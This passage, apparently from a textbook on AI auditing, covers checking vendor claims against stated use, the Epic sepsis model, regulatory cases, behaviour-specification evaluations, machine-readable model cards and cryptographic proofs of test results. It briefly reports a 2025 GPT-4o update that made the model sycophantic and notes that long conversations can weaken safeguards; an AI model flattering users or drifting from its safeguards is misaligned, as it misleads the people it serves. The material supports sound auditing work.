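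The use case card's separate entry for target persons is useful because the original model card prompts for intended users, who in this example are nurses, while the people the model affects are patients. However, UML use case diagrams leave out technical details such as the algorithm, so a use case card could supplement a model card but not replace it.

### Inside the stated use, at its edge and in practice

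With a testable statement, the auditor can measure how well the model performs inside the stated use. For the sepsis model, the auditor takes a random sample of emergency patients who meet the conditions, and a doctor reviews their records to establish which of them had sepsis. The sample must include patients who never set off an alert. If the hospital confirms diagnoses only after alerts, it won't count the cases the model missed, and the miss rate will look close to zero. A good sample can show whether the vendor's claim holds at this hospital, but not how the model performs in intensive care or how it will perform after the hospital changes its laboratory equipment.

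The auditor also needs to know how the system behaves at and beyond the limits of its stated use. The auditor can submit pairs of test records that fall on either side of a condition, such as patients aged 18 and 17, or blood counts that are 11 and 13 hours old. The software might withhold the score for the second record, show it with a warning, or show it as usual. If it shows the score as usual, the vendor has documented the limit but not built it into the product. The auditor can also measure accuracy on the most foreseeable misuses. A high miss rate in intensive care would not contradict the card, because the vendor ruled that use out, but the hospital should know how dangerous that misuse would be. These tests cannot establish how often staff go beyond the stated use.

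To find out how a system is actually used, the auditor turns to logs, contracts and interviews. Suppose a hospital alert system's stated use excludes intensive care, but 900 of the 6,000 alerts logged last year were for intensive-care beds. Then 15% of the alerts fell outside the stated use. If the vendor's contract charges the hospital for every bed, including those in intensive care, the vendor would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect this. But a contract shows only what the parties agreed to, and a log may record that an alert appeared on a screen without recording whether anyone acted on it. To find out whether the out-of-scope alerts hurt anyone, the auditor would have to check what happened to the patients.

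### When the measured rate is worse than the claim

Measured performance rarely matches the card exactly, so the auditor has to judge whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose the vendor claims the sepsis model misses 6% of true cases. The auditor finds 200 patients at the hospital who had sepsis, and the model missed 22 of them, or 11%. If the vendor's claim were true, the expected number of missed cases would be 12.

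The binomial distribution gives the probability of missing 22 or more:

P(22 or more) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 22 to 200

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 200 patients the model missed, and the other two terms together give the probability of each choice. The sum is about 0.0047, so chance alone would produce a result this bad about once in 215 such samples.

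This is the probability of the data if the claim is true, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. It also depends on some assumptions:

- *The cases are independent.* If a laboratory feed failed for a week and the model missed ten patients for that one reason, the calculation would exaggerate the evidence.
- *The claimed rate is exact.* The 6% on the card is itself an estimate, from 60 misses in 1,000 cases. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both samples, gives a probability of about 1.1%.
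- *The auditor tested only this claim.* Among 20 true claims, the chance that at least one would produce a result this unlikely is about 9%.

The evidence against the claim is still strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the hospital's miss rate runs from about 7% to 16%, which excludes the claimed 6%. A smaller sample would have given weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor had found only 50 patients with sepsis and the model had missed 6 of them (12%). A model with a true miss rate of 6% would miss at least that many about 8% of the time, so the auditor should have collected more cases before reporting a contradiction.

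Having ruled out chance, the auditor has to find the cause, because the vendor may not be at fault. The threshold is the easiest possible cause to check. Suppose the vendor tested the model at 0.5 and the hospital later raised the threshold to 0.6 because nurses complained about false alarms. The auditor looks up the scores of the 22 missed patients. If ten of them scored between 0.5 and 0.6, the model would have missed only 12 at the original setting, which is exactly 6%. The vendor's claim would be sound, and the audit finding would concern the hospital's change to the threshold.

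The patients may also be different. In the earlier example of disaggregated results, the model missed 4% of cases in group A and 24% in group B, which made up only a tenth of the total. At a hospital where group B makes up 35%, the same model should miss

0.65 × 4% + 0.35 × 24% = 11%

The auditor can check this by splitting the 200 cases by group. If the model missed 5 of 130 patients in group A and 17 of 70 in group B, its miss rate in each group has hardly changed since the vendor's test. In that case, the vendor's claim was true of its test patients but misleading for this hospital, and anyone with the breakdown by group could have predicted the problem. If the vendor published only the average, it deserves more of the blame.

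If neither explanation fits, the claim may be wrong. The auditor can run the saved model on the vendor's original test data at the original threshold. If the model misses 11% there too, the vendor made a mistake or misreported the result. If it misses 6%, the auditor should look at how the vendor assembled the data. The vendor may have dropped patients with incomplete records, for instance, or used a narrower definition of sepsis. There may also be more than one cause.

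### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known case of this kind involves a sepsis model that Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on past records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The records ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

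The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and not meaningful to doctors or patients. Epic's figure could therefore be correct for the outcome it measured and still mislead a hospital that wanted early warning. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the model's successes may have come too late to help.

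The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals in one network. The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

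These results no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded to the second version, which Epic released in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained this version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also adjust it using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Epic had told the researchers in a meeting that its own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

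| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (0 to 100) at which the model catches 60% of the cases tested | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of *all* sepsis cases caught at that score | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

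Epic's claim held up well this time. Three of the four systems matched or exceeded its range, and Michigan was just below it. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site. But the table shows why an auditor should look beyond the AUC. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the cases tested, so with Emory's threshold of 37 it would miss well over 40% of them.

The last row, calculated from the two rows that give the 60% threshold and the exclusions, shows the effect of one condition of use. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores varied too much in its tests. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Epic's reason is sensible, but a hospital that read "catches 60% of cases" without the exclusion would expect too much of the system.

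The results also depend on the unit of measurement. The figures above treat each visit as one case and count it as flagged if any score passes the threshold before sepsis begins. When Wong and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. An auditor has to know which unit the vendor used before comparing its figure with the hospital's.

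By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. An auditor at an organisation using the first version would still find the older studies relevant.

### Advertised accuracy and the regulators

US regulators have made similar comparisons under consumer-protection law. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), testing showed that the model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. The agency alleged that the developer had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting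 marketing copy.

The customers used the detector as advertised, but the model was not suited to that use. Even if accurate, a 98% score on academic essays would not have been evidence for the claim. The Federal Trade Commission later voted 3 to 0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, so an auditor could ask to see it.

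The Texas case against Pieces Technologies is less clear-cut. Pieces sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious false statements, of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a finding that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement gave no measured error rate to compare with the claim.

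Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. The company paid no penalty, but it agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Pieces also pointed out that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. This is a fair defence of inventing its own categories, but it also means a hospital could not have understood the figure without the definition.

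The claim would be very hard to test. By the formula for ruling out a failure rate, an auditor would need about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces described a cheaper process in which an AI system checks randomly selected summaries and sends any that may contain a severe hallucination to a physician. The physician can correct false alarms but doesn't see the errors the AI fails to flag. If the AI catches half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured one. An auditor should therefore ask a physician to review some unflagged summaries too.

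### Narrowing the stated use to escape blame

If auditors judge a system against its stated use, a developer has a reason to state as narrow a use as possible. The vendor of the hiring model could add "for research only; not for decisions about real applicants" to its card and keep selling to retailers. Every complaint would then concern an out-of-scope use, and the retailers would take the blame.

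The EU's definition partly answers this, because it counts the vendor's advertising as well as its card. The Act places heavier legal duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go further than the definition. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and its documents "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the intended purpose includes those uses (quoted in Smith, 2026, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*). A single disclaimer would not be enough to exclude them if the sales team promised the opposite.

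A vendor cannot change a system's purpose by putting a person in charge of the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that, in the Commission's view, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Software that screens a retailer's job applicants still has that purpose even if a recruiter reviews every rejection.

Despite these replies, a provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses in every document may still avoid the high-risk category, even if some customers ignore the exclusion. Responsibility may then pass to the customer, because a user who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations (DLA Piper, 2026). This is fair to a provider that gave a clear warning, but less helpful to rejected applicants if the customer lacks both the test data and the expertise to meet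 those obligations. The guidelines are also a non-binding draft, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Auditors can report that an exclusion is a sham without settling the legal question, by comparing it with the vendor's sales records and usage logs. If the vendor bills 40 retailers for scoring job applicants, it knows that "for research only" doesn't describe the product's use. Narrow wording is also less effective when the audit covers foreseeable misuse, because the auditor will test likely uses outside the stated one anyway.

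Many narrow statements of intended use are honest, such as the one that ruled out emotion detection for the smile detector. An exclusion is more credible if the developer gives a good reason for it, builds the limit into the software where possible, and acts when customers ignore it. An honest vendor also loses sales when it narrows the stated use, which should discourage it from excluding more than necessary.

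### Behaviour specifications for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every task, population and setting. Two other documents help define the intended use. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with the model. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond, including which requests it should refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's own specification, the Model Spec, a "formal framework for model behavior". An earlier edition, copied in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, says the usage policies complement it by covering how people should use the products.

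An auditor would check logs and contracts against the usage policy, since customers can break it, and would test the model against the specification. Neither document sets a numerical target such as a 6% miss rate, so the auditor can measure how often a model complies but usually has no published figure to compare the result with.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against three sets of published rules: OpenAI's Model Spec (46 statements), Anthropic's constitution (49) and the rules for Sparrow, a Google chatbot from 2022 (23). For each statement, GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 that covered easy and difficult cases. The model under test answered each prompt, and a judge model assessed whether the answer complied with the statement.

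The main result used each company's own model as the judge, so a company can hardly object that the judge is biased against it. If the company's model fails under this judge, there must be a problem with the rules, the model or the judge.

| Company | Answers that complied with the company's own rules |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 75.9% |
| Google | 64% |

The scores barely changed when the researchers averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies. The scores aren't estimates of everyday compliance, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers. The comparison may also be unfair to Google, because nobody outside the company knows whether Sparrow's rules still apply to its models, as Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. And 20 prompts are few for judging one rule. If a model complied with 15 of them,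 the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate would run from about 53% to 89%.

Reading the failures was more informative than counting them. Most models scored badly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, which asks the model to disclaim expertise and give only generic safety advice. In one test, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked this as a violation. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the rule's wording was wrong and that the models had followed its spirit. An auditor who reported only the score would have told OpenAI to fix the models rather than the wording.

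Rules can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values, such as business success and social equality. They compared the answers of 12 models and checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. On the requests where the 12 models disagreed most, all five OpenAI models broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often. Many of these failures involved contradictions or ambiguities in the rules. For example, a rule to assume that users have good intentions may require a model to give information that a safety rule forbids. If no answer could satisfy both rules, the auditor should report a fault in the specification, not in the model.

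The judges are another source of error. When three AI models judged the same answers, their agreement scored 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement that weak, the finding on a borderline answer can depend on which judge the auditor chooses. People should therefore review a sample of the verdicts, especially those on which the judges disagree.

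OpenAI published its own tests in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. To reduce disagreement about borderline answers, Guo and Wolfe wrote a short marking guide for each prompt and checked it against answers that people had labelled. In one test, the business running the chatbot has told it to reply with a single haiku and the user asks for three, so only an answer with one haiku complies.

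GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. Compliance rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking itself. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. OpenAI had changed the specification after training the older models, which explains some of the difference. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or frequency. The prompts also describe simple, everyday situations rather than attempts to trick the model, so they mostly test behaviour well inside the stated use.

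Even a thorough set of prompts can miss what happens after release. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), contrary to the Model Spec. Chan notes that very long conversations can also weaken a model's safeguards in ways that short tests don't reveal. He wants developers to report compliance both before and after release, keep a public record of serious violations, and state in each system card which specified behaviours they haven't tested.

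Chan also recognises that publishing compliance scores could make specifications worse, because developers might word the difficult rules vaguely or leave them out. For general-purpose models, this is the equivalent of narrowing the stated use. He suggests that businesses building on these models write their own specifications. This would help, because a hospital that offers patients a chatbot can specify the chatbot's task, users and limits far more precisely than OpenAI can.

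## Machine-readable cards and automated checks

Auditors spend time reading a model card, picking out its claims and comparing them with the previous version. If the developer writes the card as structured data, with a named field for each fact, software can do part of this work. A program can fill in some fields from the training records, list what changed between two versions and check the entries against fixed rules.

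In July 2020, Google released the Model Card Toolkit, an early tool for producing machine-readable model cards. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) describes its schema, a fixed list of fields in JSON, which is a text format that programs can read. The toolkit copied figures such as the model's accuracy and the number of examples in each class from records that Google's TensorFlow Extended software kept while training and testing the model. The developer then wrote the intended use, limitations and ethical considerations by hand. Developers with other training software could use the same schema but had to supply the figures themselves.

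*Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (Shukla, 2020) includes a card for a model that tells cats from dogs. Code calculated the model's accuracy overall and separately for cats and dogs. A person wrote that the model can't classify other animals and that it was highly accurate on both cats and dogs. If someone retrained the model and its accuracy on dogs fell, the toolkit could update the figure, but the sentence about high accuracy would stay the same until a person changed it. An auditor should therefore compare the sentences people wrote on such a card with the generated numbers.

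### Two rules run on a card

Here is part of a card for the imaginary sepsis model, with field names from CycloneDX, a current standard:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "sepsis-alert",
  "version": "4.2",
  "modelCard": {
    "quantitativeAnalysis": {
      "performanceMetrics": [{
        "type": "false negative rate",
        "value": "0.06",
        "slice": "all patients",
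        "confidenceInterval": {"lowerBound": "0.05", "upperBound": "0.08"}
      }]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "fairnessAssessments": [{
        "groupAtRisk": "group B",
        "harms": "Missed cases of sepsis"
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

An auditor could run two rules on it:

- *Every metric has a confidence interval that contains its value.* The card passes, because 0.06 lies between 0.05 and 0.08.
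- *Every group at risk has a metric of its own.* The card fails, because the vendor lists group B as at risk but gives a result only for all patients.

The failure tells the auditor to ask for group B's miss rate, which was 24% in the earlier example.

The same rules give a mixed result on the sample card for an invented text-to-speech model in OWASP CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*. The card's only metric is a word error rate of 3.2% for general English, and it lists three groups at risk, so the program would raise three flags. The flag for non-native English speakers is useful, because the card mentions lower quality for certain accents. The flag for people concerned about privacy is a false alarm, since nobody could measure a word error rate for that concern. Wording can also cause false alarms, for instance if the vendor writes "group B" in one field and "Group B patients" in another,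 so a person still has to review the flags.

Comparing versions is easier to automate. If the vendor releases version 4.3 and every result on the new card is identical to those on the old one, a program can flag the card, because the vendor may have changed the version number without repeating the tests.

### AI bills of materials

Manufacturers list a product's parts in a bill of materials so that they can find every product that contains a faulty part. Two standards now extend this idea to AI, CycloneDX from the software-security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. The standards body Ecma International adopted CycloneDX as an international standard. The second edition, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), covers machine-learning models as well as software and hardware.

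According to OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026), the working group based its model-card fields largely on Google's toolkit, which is now archived. A CycloneDX file can also identify the exact revision of a model, the models it descends from, its datasets, and the software and hardware used to train it. If researchers found a hidden fault in a widely used base model, a hospital with these files could search them for every product built on it.

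Exact identifiers also help auditors match test results to models. Developers often publish several quantised copies of a model, which store its parameters less precisely to save memory. CycloneDX lets developers identify each copy separately, so an auditor can tell which one they tested.

SPDX has fields for metrics, training settings, energy use and limitations. Its AI profile sets two conformance rules: every AI package must have exactly one declared licence, which its supplier states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the file's author judges to apply. A program can check both rules instantly, but neither requires a test result. CycloneDX recommends a model card for every model but doesn't require one either. A valid file can therefore give an auditor almost no information about how well the model works.

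The fixed categories in SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* field come from the EU's general product-safety rules. SPDX warns that they differ from those proposed for the AI Act, so a program that copied the rating into an AI Act form would introduce an error. SPDX's *limitation* field is free text, so simple rules can check little beyond whether it is empty.

Valid files can also contain errors. In one example in the CycloneDX guide, two datasets have different identifiers but the same name, UltraFeedback. The second identifier belongs to another dataset, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, so the repeated name looks like a copying mistake. A rule against repeated names would catch it, but someone would have to write that rule first.

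Both standards are still changing. SPDX (2026) released a test version of SPDX 3.1 in January. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* described a version planned for autumn 2026 in which each conclusion comes with its author, method, evidence and level of confidence. A vendor's and an auditor's figures could then appear side by side, making it much easier to see which claims an outsider had checked.

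### PASTA: comparing a card with several laws

Fixed rules work for numbers and licences, but not for deciding whether a paragraph about human oversight satisfies a law. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, built a tool that uses a language model for this. It is meant for individuals and small teams without lawyers, and works in five steps:

1. *Fill in the card.* The developer completes 23 sections in seven categories, most of them in 20 to 60 words. They include out-of-scope uses, results by group, misuse scenarios and human oversight.
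2. *Prepare the laws.* A language model divides each legal text into articles and paragraphs in a common table. The researchers used the EU's AI Act and its data-protection law (GDPR), California's consumer privacy law, Colorado's AI Act, and AIDA, a Canadian bill that never became law.
3. *Skip irrelevant pairs.* A language model rates from 0 to 5 how much each section of the card helps in judging each article. PASTA skips pairs rated 0 or 1, such as the developer's contact details and an article on risk assessment.
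4. *Score the remaining pairs.* The model Claude Sonnet 4 gives each pair a violation score from 0 (none) to 5 (clear violation), with a reason for any problem it finds.
5. *Summarise the results.* The developer gets an overall summary, a coloured grid of sections against articles, and a table of problems and suggested fixes.

To test PASTA's scores, Yang and colleagues hired three lawyers with experience of AI regulation. The lawyers separately rated 324 pairs, each made up of one of 18 articles and one of 18 sections from three cards. The researchers compared PASTA's scores with the median of the lawyers' ratings.

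| | Violation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the lawyers | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Average error, in points | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Scores within one point of the lawyers' median | 94% | 87% |

The correlations are fairly strong, but the 94% is less impressive than it looks because many of the pairs had little or no violation. A tool that gave every pair a 0 would be within one point whenever the lawyers' median was 0 or 1. PASTA also tended to score severe violations too low, and those are the cases where a compliance tool's errors matter most. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "conservative", but a developer who wants to avoid breaking the law would be safer with scores that are too high.

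The researchers ran PASTA first and gave the lawyers only the six sections of each card with the highest average violation scores. The lawyers never saw the other 17 sections, so the study also can't show how many violations PASTA missed there.

A full comparison of one card with all five texts took PASTA less than two minutes and cost about $3, and adding a law as long as the AI Act cost $4.44. The lawyers took an average of 8.7 hours for their 324 pairs, or about $435 per lawyer at their rate of $50 an hour. A developer could afford to run PASTA after every change to a card and pay a lawyer to check the most serious results.

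Yang and colleagues also asked 12 AI practitioners to use PASTA on systems they had worked on. Participants took an average of 28 minutes to fill in the card and found it mentally demanding, but several said it made them think about gaps in their documentation. They then took an average of 6.5 minutes to find problems in the report and connect them to parts of their systems. They rated the tool's usability at 73.5 out of 100, slightly above the usual benchmark of 68. Half discovered obligations they had not considered.

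The study is decent evidence that PASTA helps people notice legal duties, but it ended before anyone made changes, so it doesn't show whether their systems became more compliant. Participants were also less confident about how to fix problems than about where to find them.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

PASTA compares a card with the law. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents a tool that gives a score out of 100 for how completely a developer has documented a model. Its topics draw on the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation and on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the researchers chose the weights themselves.

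| Section | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception, bias |
| Critical risk | 20 | Weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
| Model details | 15 | Version, architecture, release date |
| Model data | 15 | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10 | Uses, users, out-of-scope uses |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Types of input and output |
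| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, software, energy |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | Safeguards |

The sections contain 36 topics (the paper's text says 23). For each topic, the software searches the web for the developer's model cards, reports, blog posts and code pages. Three language models read the results and each label the information on that topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The software then combines the majority labels and the weights into a score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The three language models may all give the same wrong label, and Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing the labels with those of human readers, so the accuracy of the scores is unknown.

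Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on three topics worth four points each. Across all 50 models, they lost 74% of the available points on deception, 62% on hallucinations and 58% on child safety. Some of these gaps are reasonable, because the 50 included vision models, and a developer has little reason to test whether an image classifier deceives people in conversation.

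The choice of topics and weights has a large effect on the ranking. In the same month, xAI scored only 14 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The two results can both be right, because the index covers a much wider range of company practices, whereas the Atlas gives 45 points to safety tests and critical risks, the main subjects of xAI's card for Grok 4.1. Neither score alone is a complete measure of xAI's transparency.

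Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Only about 20% mentioned interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. Many entries on safety and bias were superficial.

The figure for out-of-scope uses is far higher than the 1% that Kadasi and colleagues found among sentiment models. The difference doesn't show an improvement, because the newer sample covered many kinds of model.

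The documents in the study used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. This is a good argument for a shared schema. A program can find the "useCases" entry in any CycloneDX file, but in ordinary cards it would have to recognise dozens of headings for the same information.

### False cards and machine-written cards

PASTA and the Atlas check only what developers have written. If the sepsis vendor changed group B's miss rate on the card from 24% to 5% and added a plausible confidence interval, the card would pass both rules above, PASTA would be less likely to report a problem, and the Atlas would still count the entry as detailed. To detect the false figure, an auditor would have to test the model or inspect the original records.

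Automated scores can also discourage honesty. One participant in the PASTA study said that if the tool flagged something, they might simply delete it from the card. A vendor could likewise delete an admission that its model works badly for some patients. The Atlas, by contrast, gives developers points for adding detail, whether or not the detail is true. Mamirov and colleagues argue that readers will notice selective disclosure when they compare developers or follow one over time. That may work for omissions, but such comparisons won't reveal a convincing false number.

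Developers can now produce convincing text with very little effort. Mamirov and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used language models to write model cards automatically. A language model can copy a model's architecture from a configuration file, but the files may not record which uses the developer ruled out or which groups it tested. The language model should then leave those entries blank, because a plausible but false entry is harder to detect than a missing one.

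Yang and colleagues saw related errors when they used a language model to write compliance notes. When they asked for more than about 15 comparisons at once, the notes became shorter and less accurate and often left out key details of the law. In one sample result, the model gave the name "Crop Health Monitor" a violation score of 3 because it might suggest real-time monitoring, a concern that a human reviewer would probably dismiss. Writing a model card from a large set of project files is a different task, but it also requires summarising a lot of text without dropping or inventing facts.

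Even a low error rate adds up over a whole card. If a machine-written card contains 30 factual statements and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Human review is a limited safeguard, since participants in the DocML trial left most planted errors uncorrected. A better safeguard is to make the software link each statement to the file or test record it came from, and leave the field empty if no source exists.

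### Proving that a developer ran a test

Cryptography can help guard against one kind of false entry, a made-up test result. An auditor could normally check a result by repeating the test, but many developers keep their models' parameters private. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, here the parameters.

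Call the model f, its secret parameters W and a test input x. The method has five steps:

1. *Set up.* Software converts the model into a list of mathematical constraints that every correct calculation must satisfy. It produces a proving key for the developer and a verification key for everyone else.
2. *Run the test.* The developer runs the model on a public dataset in the usual way and records each output, y = f(x, W).
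3. *Prove each output.* The developer uses the proving key to create a proof, π, that the model really does produce y from x. The proof includes H(W), a hash of the parameters. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the parameters.
4. *Publish the result.* The developer publishes the score with the proofs. Anyone can use the verification key to check that the outputs are genuine and all came from the model with the hash H(W).
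5. *Check the model in use.* A customer who later receives an answer can ask for a proof that it came from a model with the same hash.

Checking which model produced an answer matters because a company could earn a good score with one model and then sell a cheaper one. Customers don't need to check every answer. If the company used the cheaper model for 5% of answers, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

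Creating the proofs is slow, although checking them is quick:

| Model | Parameters | Time to create one proof | Time to check it | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Small transformer language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

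A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. Proving 1,000 one-token answers from the largest of these models would take about 32 days if the proofs ran one after another. South and colleagues concluded that their system was not yet practical for the most advanced models, which are much larger.

Secure hardware is much faster but requires trust in its manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall result. The hardware signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and the record goes into a public log. This process hides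 the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, which makes it harder to train the model on those questions.

The researchers tested a quantised copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running it in their secure environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for a less compressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the extra cost was due to the secure environment's inability to use a graphics processor. They expect newer secure processors to cut the overhead to about five times.

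The quantised copy answered 51.4% of general-knowledge test questions correctly, while the original model answered 58.9%. A signed result for one copy is therefore not reliable evidence of how another performs. The hardware can sign a record that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the record doesn't show that they perform equally well.

A simpler option is to have a trusted host run the test. *Compliance Cards* (2024) describes a Hugging Face feature that runs tests on the company's own servers and gives developers signed results to put on their model cards.

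| | Signed by a host | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the parameters | The developer and the host | Only the developer, if the hardware is secure | Only the developer |
| What the reader has to trust | The host | The hardware maker | The cryptography and the software that creates the proof |
| Main drawback | The developer must share the model | A flaw in the hardware could leak the model or the test | Very slow for large models |

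*Laminator* (2024) proposes hardware-signed records for other parts of a card: the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, and the dataset the developer used to train it. The dataset record would let an auditor check the card's training-data entry instead of relying on the developer's word.

A valid proof shows that a particular model gave particular outputs on particular data, but not that the developer kept the test questions out of the training data or published all its results. A developer could run 20 tests and prove only the best result. Privacy can also hide poor results for some groups. South and colleagues offer a version of the proof that reveals only the overall score, which would let the sepsis vendor prove an average miss rate of 6% without disclosing the 24% rate for group B. An auditor should also ask for a proof of each group's result.

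Cryptography also cannot establish that the test measured the right thing. Epic could have produced a valid proof of the accuracy it reported for the first version of its sepsis model. The proof would have shown that the calculation was correct, but not that billing codes were a good way to decide who had sepsis.

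## What laws require developers to document and have audited

A developer that publishes a signed test result usually does so by choice. Laws can remove some of that choice by fixing what the developer must write, who receives the document and who checks it. This was the position in December 2026:

| Law | Who must comply | Document due | Who checks it | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
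| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring, or in products such as medical devices | Technical documentation and instructions for use | The provider or an outside "notified body", then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
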